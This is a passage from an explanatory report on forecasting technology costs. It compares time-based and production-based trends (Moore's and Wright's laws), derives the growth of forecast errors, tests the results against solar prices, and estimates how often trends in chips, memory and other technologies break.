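Growth in cumulative production slows toward 5% gradually, because each year's output is still large compared with everything the industry has made before. In the first year, cumulative production grows by 24%, and cost falls almost as fast as it did before. After five years, the annual decline in cost has roughly halved. It eventually approaches 1.6% a year, at which rate cost takes 44 years to halve instead of 8.

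This cost follows a single straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes, but its trend over time shows a lasting break. A forecast that extended the old time trend from year 0 would be only about $1 too low after a year, but after 20 years the actual cost would be 2.7 times the forecast.

If time and experience each contributed half of the original decline, the slowdown would be milder. The half due to time would continue unchanged, and cost would eventually fall by about 4.9% a year, compared with a steady 8.1% under a pure version of Moore's law.

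The question matters most for the fastest trends. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the four technologies whose costs fell fastest also had the fastest growth in cumulative production, which doubled every 10 to 14 months. The next fastest growth was in polypropylene, a plastic, with a doubling time of about 20 months. For transistors, a Wright exponent of 0.85 and the growth in cumulative production together give the observed 39% annual fall in cost. If cumulative production had grown by only 5% a year, the same exponent would give a fall of about 4% a year. Wright's law may not explain the progress in chips, but if it does, that progress depended on production growing at a rate that few industries can sustain for long.

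Solar and wind power may soon provide a clearer test of whether progress follows time or cumulative production. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) collected about 20,000 data points on costs and installations and found no significant departure so far from exponential growth in capacity. They calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Once it does, forecasts based on time will diverge from those based on cumulative production.

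For solar, the two assumptions give modestly different forecasts for 2050. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the levelised cost of electricity, the average cost of generating a unit of electricity over a plant's lifetime. Their median forecast for 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if solar costs continue to fall exponentially with time, and $12 to $15 if costs follow Wright's law and installation slows along plausible paths to a low-carbon energy system.

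The higher figures are 50% to almost 90% above the lower one. But the investment cost of solar has been falling by about 12% a year, so the difference equals only three to five years of progress at that rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider it small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast. A long-range forecast can therefore still be useful even when a slowdown ends the exponential trend, particularly if growth remains fast for another decade first.

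### Costs that do not fall with either

Some parts of a technology may not become cheaper with either time or production. Baumgärtner and Farmer divide the investment cost of a wind farm into the turbine and the "balance of system", which covers everything else, including installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980. Balance-of-system costs have varied considerably between countries and years, but their average has not fallen over almost three decades.

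Suppose the turbine and the balance of system each cost $500 per kilowatt. If only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year, the total initially falls by 2% a year. After 25 years the turbine costs $180, the total is $680, and the total is falling by only about 1% a year. It can never go below $500. Someone who looked only at total cost would see an exponential trend fade, even though turbine costs were still falling by 4% a year.

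On this basis, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. Choosing Moore's law or Wright's law makes little difference to the forecast. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines have made wind power cheaper but are also harder to install, which offsets what installers learn from experience. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and the balance-of-system cost of solar farms has fallen by about 12% a year, the same rate as the cost of the panels.

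The floor is itself an extrapolation. Baumgärtner and Farmer found no significant decline in these wind costs under several assumptions about how far in advance developers buy their turbines. But they derived most of the figures by subtracting turbine costs from total investment costs, and they did not test their global model separately because the data series are so short. If installers found a cheaper way to put up large turbines, the floor would fall too.

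A forecaster who uses Wright's law must also decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines this problem for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main commercial types need different materials and manufacturing processes, so experience with one may not lower the cost of the other. Installation costs may depend on local experience, while the cost of the machines may depend on production worldwide. Plausible choices about which production to count together lead to widely different cost forecasts. If trade barriers keep Chinese and Western manufacturers from learning from each other, each group learns mainly from its own output, and costs fall more slowly than total world production would suggest.

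## How fast do forecast errors grow?

Any forecast of a technology's cost will have some error, whether it is based on time or cumulative production. The likely size of the error depends on how far ahead the forecast extends and how much past data it uses. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this size from a simple model and tested it on their 53 improving technologies.

### Why shocks accumulate

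In symbols, Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift, and n(t) is that year's shock, which has an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. Each year's cost starts from last year's cost, so it has no tendency to return to a trend line. If a shortage of materials makes a product 20% more expensive, the product stays 20% above its old path unless later shocks cancel the first.

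In the straight-line model that Nagy and colleagues used, a shortage this year has no effect on next year's cost, so the best forecast is that the cost returns to the line. If forecasters knew the line exactly, they could predict the cost 20 years ahead as accurately as next year's, whereas under a random walk the 20-year forecast would be less accurate.

Most of the cost series are too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish between the two models. The main evidence for the random walk is that it forecasts better on average, especially a few years ahead.

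### The error formula

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and extended it at the average rate of the last m yearly changes:

forecast of y(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ

The estimated drift μ̂ is the difference between the last and first values in the window, divided by m. The values in between cancel out, so an unusual price in either end year distorts the estimate.

The forecast error has two parts:

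error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The second part is the easier one. Independent shocks with a variance of K² each add up to a variance of τK² after τ years. The first part arises because μ̂ is an average of m noisy changes and therefore has a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in the slope is multiplied by the number of years, and its variance by the square of that number, which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add:

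variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error, √(τ + τ²/m), in multiples of the yearly volatility.

| Years ahead (τ) | 5 yearly changes (m) | 15 changes | 33 changes | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

A longer history hardly improves a forecast for next year, but it nearly halves the error of a forecast 20 years ahead. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, which means the forecast extends as far into the future as the data extend into the past. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the slope, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. With data on five yearly changes, uncertainty about the slope makes up 80% of the variance 20 years ahead.

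Lafond and colleagues extended the formula to Wright's law. The future shocks still contribute τ, but the second term becomes

(τ²/m) · r_f² / (r_p² + s²)

where r_f is the average growth rate of cumulative production over the forecast period, r_p is the average over the past, and s² is the variance of past growth. If production keeps growing at one steady rate, the fraction equals 1 and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. If past growth was steady and future growth is half as fast, the fraction is only a quarter, because there is less new experience by which to multiply a mistake in the Wright exponent. This assumes that Wright's law is correct.

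### Shocks that last two years

The plain random walk gives errors that are too small. In the hindcasts, the average squared error was about twice what the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the following year:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

With θ = 0.63, a shock that raises the logarithm of cost by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year, and the total increase of 0.163 is permanent. The correlation between changes in the logarithm of cost in consecutive years is 0.45.

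The error variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

When θ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. When θ is 0.63 and the history and horizon are both long, the variance is about 1.9 times as large, so the standard deviation is nearly 40% larger. The correction widens the error bands but does not change the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond tried using the correlation to improve the forecasts themselves, but this reduced errors by only a few percent.

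Some of this correlation is an artefact of the data. Many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and Working showed in 1960 that averaging a pure random walk creates a correlation between successive changes. As the number of points averaged in each year grows, the correlation approaches 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27. Farmer and Lafond's estimates of θ for the individual series are close to this. Leaving out eight implausible ones, they average 0.27, or 0.25 when series that supply more forecasts get more weight.

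They chose 0.63 because simulated data with that value gave forecast errors of the right size, not because those estimates produced it. The value therefore corrects for everything that enlarges forecast errors, and carried-over shocks may be only one of the causes.

### The hindcasts

For each technology, Farmer and Lafond used every run of six consecutive yearly costs (five yearly changes) to forecast the cost in every later year of the series. The table below shows examples of this method applied to solar module prices, picked for contrast. The prices are yearly, in 2021 dollars per watt, from Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023).

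| Data used | Estimated drift | Forecast | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | −0.26 | $2.44 in 1990 | $10.53 |
| 1985–1990 | −0.07 | $5.19 in 2000 | $5.66 |
| 2003–2008 | −0.03 | $3.63 in 2013 | $0.73 |
| 1975–2008 | −0.10 | $2.51 in 2013 | $0.73 |

A forecaster in 1980 would have extended the solar industry's fast early progress and predicted a price less than a quarter of the real one. A forecaster in 2008 who used only the previous five years of data, during a price plateau, would have predicted a price five times too high. Using the full history would have given a better estimate of the slope, but the forecast would still have been more than three times too high. Part of that error comes from a change in the data source. The underlying prices from 2010 onwards are for modules sold in Europe, according to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025).

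Raw errors aren't comparable across technologies, since a factor of two is an ordinary miss for computer memory but a very large one for milk. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth factor from the formula. If the model is right, the scaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and horizon. This should be a Student t distribution, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, because each window has too few changes to estimate volatility reliably.

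The 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead overlap heavily, so ordinary significance tests can't be used. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated datasets with the same number of technologies, series lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one, ran the same forecasts on them, and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

With θ at 0.63, the size of the errors matched the formula at nearly every horizon, though errors one and two years ahead were slightly larger than predicted. The pooled errors also fitted the expected distribution (p-values of 0.16 to 0.21). A θ of 0.25 failed the test of the distribution, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.011, and a θ of zero failed by more. Farmer and Lafond had fitted θ to the average size of the errors, so the match in average size doesn't independently confirm the formula. But a formula with one adjustable number could easily have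 failed to match 20 horizons at once. At long horizons, the errors also grew in parallel with the formula for every θ they tried, so that part of the result doesn't depend on the fit.

### Longer histories and slower progress

Farmer and Lafond compared forecasts based on windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes. Errors shrank as the window grew, by roughly the amount that a stable process would imply, and were smallest at 16. They found the same pattern with windows of up to 35 changes, though only five technologies remain at that length. If slopes changed often, the older data would tend to mislead forecasters rather than reduce their errors.

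They also found no significant bias towards overestimating or underestimating costs in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, costs tended to end up higher than predicted, so progress was slower than the trend implied. A 12-year forecast requires at least 18 yearly observations, which only 20 of the 53 technologies have. The slowdown could therefore be typical of ageing trends or peculiar to a few long series.

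### Could the test have missed the breaks?

Farmer and Lafond's claim that trend breaks do not overwhelm the forecasts is true in the sense that the errors have a predictable size, even though they include the effects of every break in the 53 series. But the errors are large enough that a technology could stop improving entirely and still stay within the expected range.

A drift of −0.07 and a volatility of 0.07 are both typical of the sample. When a technology with these values is forecast 20 years ahead from five yearly changes, the corrected formula gives the forecast error a standard deviation of 0.92, or a factor of 2.5 in either direction. If the cost stopped falling after ten years, it would end up twice as high as forecast. That error is less than one standard deviation, so it would look unremarkable even though the trend had ended.

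Comparing windows is more informative, but it can detect only severe breaks. The figures below are root-mean-square errors in estimating this typical technology's current yearly drift from past changes, assuming that 3% of trends break each year. They exclude correlated shocks and count at most one break per window.

| What happens at a break | Error with 4 changes | Error with 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
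| No breaks occur | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| The slope halves | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| The cost stops falling | 0.038 | 0.031 |

The longer window gives smaller errors in every row. If breaks usually halved the slope, its advantage would be almost as large as it would be without breaks, and the real data are too noisy to show the difference. If 3% of trends stopped completely every year, most of the advantage would disappear. Farmer and Lafond's finding that errors shrank about as much as expected is therefore evidence against frequent complete stops, but not against frequent moderate changes of slope.

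The high value of θ may result from breaks in the trends. When a slope changes, the yearly changes fall on the same side of the old average for several years in a row, which makes successive changes look correlated and enlarges the forecast errors. This could explain some of the gap between the θ of 0.25 measured within the series and the 0.63 needed to match the forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond suggest another possible explanation, that θ is hard to estimate from such short series.

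By excluding technologies that weren't improving, they also removed some breaks in trend before the test began. A typical technology, with 15 yearly observations, has about a 1% chance of failing their test for improvement if its trend continues throughout, but about a one-third chance if its cost stops falling halfway through. The sample therefore underrepresents the cases in which extrapolation would have been most over-optimistic. In an unselected sample, the tendency towards slower progress would probably be stronger and might appear before year 12.

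The error bands are therefore best applied to a technology that will still count as improving once its full record is available. A forecaster who is unsure of that should use wider bands, with most of the extra width on the side of slower progress.

### Faster technologies are more volatile

The formula gives errors in multiples of the volatility, and volatility rises with speed. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line is

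K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

It accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. The next table combines it with the corrected error formula for forecasts ten years ahead, based on 15 yearly changes.

| Drift | Volatility from the line | Median forecast, as a share of today's cost | One standard deviation | The same, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.04 | 74% | factor of 1.3 | 7.8 |
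| −0.10 | 0.10 | 37% | factor of 1.7 | 5.2 |
| −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.7% | factor of 8.9 | 4.4 |

The cost of a fast-improving technology in a given year is harder to predict than that of a slow one, but the date at which it reaches a given cost is somewhat easier to predict. For a technology that improves as fast as transistors, the forecast cost can easily be wrong by a factor of nine, but the actual cost falls by that factor in 4.4 years.

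Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect the relation between drift and volatility in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations. Their selection rule probably also contributes, because it removed slow technologies with erratic costs, such as American corn, which had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17. The rule can't explain why the fastest technologies are so volatile, but there are only five of them. Individual technologies can lie far from the line. At a drift of −0.10, the line gives a volatility of 0.10, but the volatility of solar modules is 0.15.

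### The solar forecast and what happened

Farmer and Lafond used the model to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, when a watt of capacity cost $0.82, to 2030. From 33 yearly price changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15.

Over 17 years the expected change in the logarithm of price is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7, so the median forecast for 2030 is $0.15 in 2013 dollars. The error calculation starts with τ + τ²/m, which is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8. The correction for θ = 0.63 raises this to 47.4. The standard deviation of the logarithm of price is 0.15 times the square root of 47.4, or 1.03, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in price in either direction. The range within two standard deviations of the median is about 2 cents to $1.18.

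There is about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013, since that would require a forecast error of at least +1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations. Without the correction for correlated shocks, the standard deviation would be 0.76 and the chance just over 1%.

Prices then fell faster than the median forecast. In Gapminder's series, they dropped by 64% between 2013 and 2021, or 12% a year, while the forecast implied a total drop of 55%. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports, using figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), that prices fell sharply between 2022 and 2025 as Chinese manufacturers undercut one another, then stayed roughly level into early 2026.

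The median forecast for 2026 is $0.22 in 2013 dollars, with a standard deviation of 0.86. The next table compares it with recent prices in three markets for TOPCon modules, now the mainstream type. The comparison uses an assumed US inflation of about 40% since 2013. The Chinese price is from pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026), the European one from PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026), and the American one from S&P Global (2026).

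| Market | Price per watt | In 2013 dollars | Distance from the median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports from China, November 2026 | $0.106 | $0.08 | 1.3 standard deviations below |
| Europe, September 2026 | $0.128 | $0.09 | 1.0 below |
| United States, second quarter of 2026 | $0.34 | $0.24 | 0.1 above |

All three prices are well inside the 95% band. The American price almost exactly matches the model's forecast, while the Chinese price is a third of the forecast. None of the three continues the series that Farmer and Lafond used, which came from market research firms, and the difference between markets is larger than the best-case forecast error over 13 years. One outcome also can't validate the error bands, because bands this wide would have contained most plausible prices.

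The recent low prices also reflect competition more than the cost of making a module. The Shanghai Metals Market's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) found that prices in October 2026 were close to most manufacturers' cash costs, which leaves little room for further cuts unless production gets cheaper.

Module prices have risen since early 2025. The Chinese export benchmark was $0.084 in February 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global module prices stable-to-soft amid mixed sentiments* (2025), so the November 2026 price is 26% higher. Part of the increase is due to China's decision to end a 9% tax rebate on exports, which pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026) links to a jump of more than 30% in January. After inflation, prices are about 1.5 standard deviations above what the model would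 have forecast in February 2025, which is too small a gap to distinguish a break in the trend from an ordinary run of bad years. In IRENA's annual cost report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) expect the cost of solar power to keep falling until 2035, but more slowly than before.

The two statistical models now forecast opposite price changes over the next few years. If prices returned to a fixed line through the 2013 forecast, they would double from the current Chinese level of $0.106 to about $0.21 by 2030, in 2026 dollars. Under the random walk, the fall in prices since 2013 is permanent, and the same drift of −0.10 would lower the price to about $0.07.

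## How often do trends break, and in which direction?

To count breaks, researchers need a rule for telling a lasting change of slope from a run of unusual years. They usually test whether two straight lines fit the logarithm of cost or performance much better than one. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the number of breaks they count depends on how much better they require the fit to be.

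### How to detect a break

A single exponential trend has the form

log y(t) = α + βt + ε(t)

Here y is performance, β is the slope and ε is the deviation from the line. To allow for a break at date τ, researchers add a term that changes the slope by γ from then on:

log y(t) = α + βt + γ(t − τ) + ε(t), for t later than τ

The two lines meet at τ, so this version allows a change of slope but not a sudden jump. A computer tries every possible τ and keeps the one that fits best.

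With two more parameters, γ and τ, the broken line can follow random fluctuations that a single line would ignore. An information criterion corrects for this by adding a penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The model with the lower score wins. With 20 data points, the two extra parameters add 6.0 to the score. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, the broken line must reduce the sum of squared deviations by at least 26% to make up for that. The Akaike criterion (AIC) has a smaller penalty of 2 per parameter, and the required reduction is 18%.

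Deviations from a trend are often not independent. If the cost follows a random walk, one shock keeps it above its old trend line for years, which can look like a change of slope. A test that assumes independent deviations will therefore find too many breaks.

Choosing segments by eye makes false breaks even more likely. If a technology had the drift (−0.10) and volatility (0.15) of solar modules and its trend never broke, the difference in average yearly change between two neighbouring five-year periods would still have a standard deviation of 0.095, almost as large as the trend itself. Anyone who searches 40 years of such data for a period when progress sped up or slowed will usually find one. The investor Steve Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

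Whether a trend appears to break also depends on the curve it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. It found eleven jumps in tonnage worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper and steeper as it approaches a fixed date.

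### Six measures of information technology that accelerated

In their 2011 study, Nagy and colleagues applied such tests to Koh and Magee's six long curves for storing, transmitting and processing information. They allowed for correlated deviations and compared a constant exponential with three alternatives:

- two joined exponentials
- a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially
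- a power function, in which the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year

The power function is

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. Otherwise the doubling time changes by 0.693λ each year. With a λ of −0.1, for example, it shrinks by about 0.07 years every year, or seven years over a century. When the doubling time eventually reaches zero, the formula gives infinite performance. Growth must therefore stop following the formula before that date, but the estimated dates were too uncertain to be useful.

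λ was significantly below zero for all six measures, so the researchers rejected a constant exponential in every case. Doubling times had become shorter. Two joined exponentials also fitted significantly better than one for all six. On the BIC, the joined exponentials beat the power function for five of the six measures, but the differences were too small to settle the matter. The data could not distinguish one abrupt acceleration from a gradual one.

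The number of breaks depends on whether the change was abrupt, in which case each curve has one upward break in about a century, or gradual, in which case the slope was never constant and there is no break to date. For forecasting, joined exponentials imply that the latest rate will continue, while the power function implies ever faster progress. Nagy and colleagues expected the joined version to predict poorly, because a model that allows two trends gives no reason to rule out a third.

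Nagy and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which found a major break in his own measures of processing speed around the Second World War, about when vacuum tubes began to replace mechanical calculators. They did not interpret the best-fitting dates in their own data as technological revolutions. All of these curves join successive technologies into one series, which affects their shape.

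A constant rate can still describe the same data well over shorter periods. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) added recent processors to Koh and Magee's data on computations per dollar and found that the exponential trend was continuing. Farmer and Lafond think the long-run acceleration suggests that Moore's law may hold reasonably well only over periods of 50 years or less.

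### Processor clock speed

Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote their survey to correct a common impression among readers of popular books that all information technology always improves exponentially. One of their clearest counterexamples is clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second.

Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971, according to *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. In October 2004 Intel's fastest chip ran at 3.6 gigahertz, and the company had abandoned plans for a 4-gigahertz Pentium, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). Clock speed had grown by 29% a year for 33 years. It has stagnated at 4 gigahertz since 2005, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted by jpluimers in *Dennard scaling* (2025). Even a speed of 6 gigahertz in 2025 would mean growth of only 2.5% a year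 since 2004, whereas the old rate would have brought processors to about 800 gigahertz.

Clock speeds stalled because of heat. A chip's power use rises with its frequency and with the square of its voltage. Danowitz and colleagues found that voltage fell more slowly than transistors shrank, while frequency rose much faster than the transistors' own speed. Designers raised frequency this much by dividing each instruction into a larger number of shorter steps, from two in the Intel 386 of 1985 to more than 30 in a late Pentium 4. Without these changes, processors would have run at only about 500 megahertz in 2012. Power per square millimetre rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also names power as the main reason clock speeds stalled.

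The semiconductor industry's own planners did not predict the break in clock speeds. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that actual speeds fell well short of the projections in a 2002 semiconductor roadmap, which extended to 2016. The date of the break is debatable even in hindsight, since Muehlhauser and Rieber put it in 2004, whereas Danowitz and colleagues describe frequencies as stagnant since 2000.

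Other measures of the same chips kept improving. Performance on a single sequence of instructions, known as single-thread performance, grew by more than 50% a year from the mid-1980s until about 2004, according to the National Research Council. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) estimated, from a line drawn by eye through benchmark results, that it grew 28-fold between 1996 and 2004 but only 4.6-fold over the next eight years, or 21% a year. A forecast that repeated the earlier gain would have been six times too high by 2012. Meanwhile, transistor counts kept doubling about every two years as manufacturers put several processors on one chip. The trend in processors therefore stopped, slowed or continued, depending on the measure.

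### Memory and disks

Growth in the capacity of DRAM chips, the main working memory of computers, slowed in steps. According to a textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, which Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, manufacturers quadrupled chip capacity every three years for two decades (59% a year). From 1998, capacity doubled only every two years (41% a year), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once (19% a year).

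The decline in DRAM's price per bit started to slow later. According to figures from the market research firm IC Insights, reported in I-Connect007's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018), the price fell by an average of 33% a year from 1978 to 2012 and by only 3% a year from 2012 to 2017. The second average depends heavily on the end year, because the price jumped by 47% in 2017. If the period ended in 2016, the average decline would be about 13% a year, which is still a marked slowdown.

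A single line fitted to 60 years of prices can hide such a slowdown, because a few slow years at the end barely change its slope. In AI Impacts (2020), an exponential fitted to DRAM prices from 1957 to 2018 gives an average decline of 36% a year, and the data appear to follow it. But according to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, prices since 2010 have fallen by only 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop takes about 14 years.

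Prices then barely fell for several more years. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* puts the most common type of DRAM chip at around $3 per gigabyte when it first went into high-volume production. The price later peaked at almost $5 and was back at about $3 eight years after the introduction.

The price has risen steeply since autumn 2025. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (2026) puts the increase for DRAM chips at over 600% as of February 2026. If that figure is right, the increase far exceeds the 47% jump of 2017, which was the largest annual increase since 1978, and cancels about 12 years of progress at the post-2010 pace. In past shortages, high prices led buyers to cut back and manufacturers to expand production, which brought prices down again. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* argues that demand from AI data centres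 has changed this cycle, because their operators care more about securing memory than about its price. Whether the shortage is a trend break depends on how fast prices fall once it ends.

The price of SRAM, the faster memory inside processors, fell steeply from 1980 to 1990 and more slowly afterwards. For hard disks, Muehlhauser and Rieber found that the cost per gigabyte fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed fairly flat until the data ended in 2014. Some computing companies had set their own prices expecting disks to keep getting cheaper, and struggled to honour those prices. A flood should cause only a temporary deviation, so the three flat years may have had another cause as well, but three years is too short to establish a new slope.

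### Breaks towards faster progress

The trend in DNA sequencing costs broke in the opposite direction in 2008, when new machines arrived and costs began to fall faster. If costs fell at the MIT rate of 25% a year until then, they must have fallen by roughly 80% a year over the next five years to produce the 57% average in Farmer and Lafond's data. This estimate is rough because it combines two datasets, but a forecaster who extended the old rate from 2008 would have predicted a 2013 cost hundreds of times too high.

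AI Impacts searched for sudden progress more broadly, in 38 trends. It compared each new record with the level that the past rate would have produced, and expressed the difference in years. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop transatlantic flight, caused clear jumps of more than a century. The average rate of these clear jumps was 0.1% per trend per year. Such jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them.

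A discontinuity is a jump in level, but it often comes with a change in the rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counted sharp changes in that rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The intensity of the brightest artificial light, for example, grew by about 0.5% a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards, although that trend was linear rather than exponential.

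Progress can also pause for a long time after a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures no one built a larger one for about 40 years.

A series without jumps can still change slope, so smoothness alone doesn't make it an unbroken trend. AI Impacts looked at a measure that combines the capacity and distance of communication links, and found no jump between 1840 and 2015 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet Nagy and colleagues found that progress in transmitting information had accelerated.

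Several studies look for breaks in learning rates, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. Wei, Smith and Sohn (2017), in *Non-constant learning rates in retrospective experience curve analyses*, found that the cost decline had steepened in five of six energy-related technologies (83%), including fluorescent lighting. They linked each change at least partly to government standards and incentives. An earlier laboratory report with the same title also found five accelerations, but among eight technologies (63%). All eight had a known history of government programmes, so they are a poor guide to technologies without such support.

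In *A retrospective analysis of compact fluorescent lamp experience curves*, Smith, Wei and Sohn searched for break points instead of fitting one constant curve. They estimated a learning rate of 21% from 1990 to 1997. After 1998 it was 51% in the worldwide data and 79% in the North American data. The large gap between the two later estimates suggests that the North American figure includes progress made elsewhere. These breaks are in the relation between cost and production, so the trend over time may not steepen if production slows at the same time.

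Military production offers evidence of the opposite pattern. *Cost Estimating Using a New Learning Curve Theory for Non-Constant Production Rates* (Hogan, Elshaw and colleagues, 2020) examined 169 items made for the US Department of Defense. A curve with a diminishing learning rate fit the items' costs better than one with a constant rate, although the improvement in fit varied too much for a reliable average.

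### A rough break rate

The table below combines the series that have approximate dates and rates of change. A plus sign marks a censored lifetime. The dates for solar modules, wind turbines and transistor counts come from sources discussed in earlier sections.

| Series | Years observed | Break | Years before break | Yearly change before | Yearly change after | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
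| Transistors per chip | 1965–2021 | 1975 | 10+ | +100% | +41% | slowdown |
| Processor clock speed | 1971–2025 | 2004 | 33 | +29% | +0.5% | stop |
| Single-thread performance | 1985–2012 | 2004 | 19+ | over +50% | +21% | slowdown |
| DRAM capacity per chip, first break | 1978–2010 | 1998 | 20+ | +59% | +41% | slowdown |
| DRAM capacity per chip, second break | same series | 2006 | 8 | +41% | +19% | slowdown |
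| DRAM price per bit | 1978–2017 | 2012 | 34+ | −33% | −3% | near stop |
| SRAM price | 1980–2010 | 1990 | 10+ | steep fall | slower fall | slowdown |
| Hard disk price per gigabyte | 1981–2014 | 2011 | 30+ | steeper than −39% | about 0% | stop, possibly temporary |
| DNA sequencing cost | 1970–2013 | 2008 | 38+ | −25% | about −80% | acceleration |
| Solar module price | 1980–2021 | none | 41+ | −10% to −12% | – | – |
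| Wind turbine cost | 1980–2025 | none | 45+ | −4% | – | – |
| Maximum light intensity | 1800–2008 | 1943 | 143+ | +0.5% | +90% | acceleration |

Only two of these trends, clock speed until 2004 and DRAM capacity from 1998 to 2006, have a known beginning and end, so averaging the "years before break" column would not give a typical lifetime.

Dividing the number of breaks by the years of observation makes better use of the data. Excluding light intensity, where progress was barely noticeable before the break, leaves nine breaks in 400 series-years, or 2.3% a year. If that rate stayed constant, half of all trends would break within about 30 years. Including light intensity lowers the rate to 1.6%. Excluding it but counting the hard disk series as unbroken, in case the interruption was temporary, leaves eight breaks, or 2.0% a year.

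The breaks are not independent. Clock speed and single-thread performance slowed in the same year for the same reason, and the later slowdowns in DRAM capacity and price probably share causes. If all processor measures count as one series and all memory measures as another, seven separate breaks remain in 261 series-years, or 2.7% a year. Even if these seven came from a random sample, they would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 5.5% a year.

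The sample is far from random. Five of the twelve rows come from Muehlhauser and Rieber, who were looking for trends that had stopped being exponential. Trends that didn't break attract less attention, so the table probably overstates how often technology trends break in general. Six of the ten series behind the 2.3% figure come from the chip industry. The table provides almost no evidence about chemicals, which dominate the Santa Fe data, or about technologies that failed within a few years.

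AI Impacts' collection of trends that had stopped includes 18 plateaus in about 460 years of progress, a similar rate of 3.9% a year. This rate is also likely to be too high. So a break rate of a few per cent a year is plausible for trends that someone had reason to examine, but the rate for an ordinary improving technology may well be lower.

### Slowdowns, stops and accelerations

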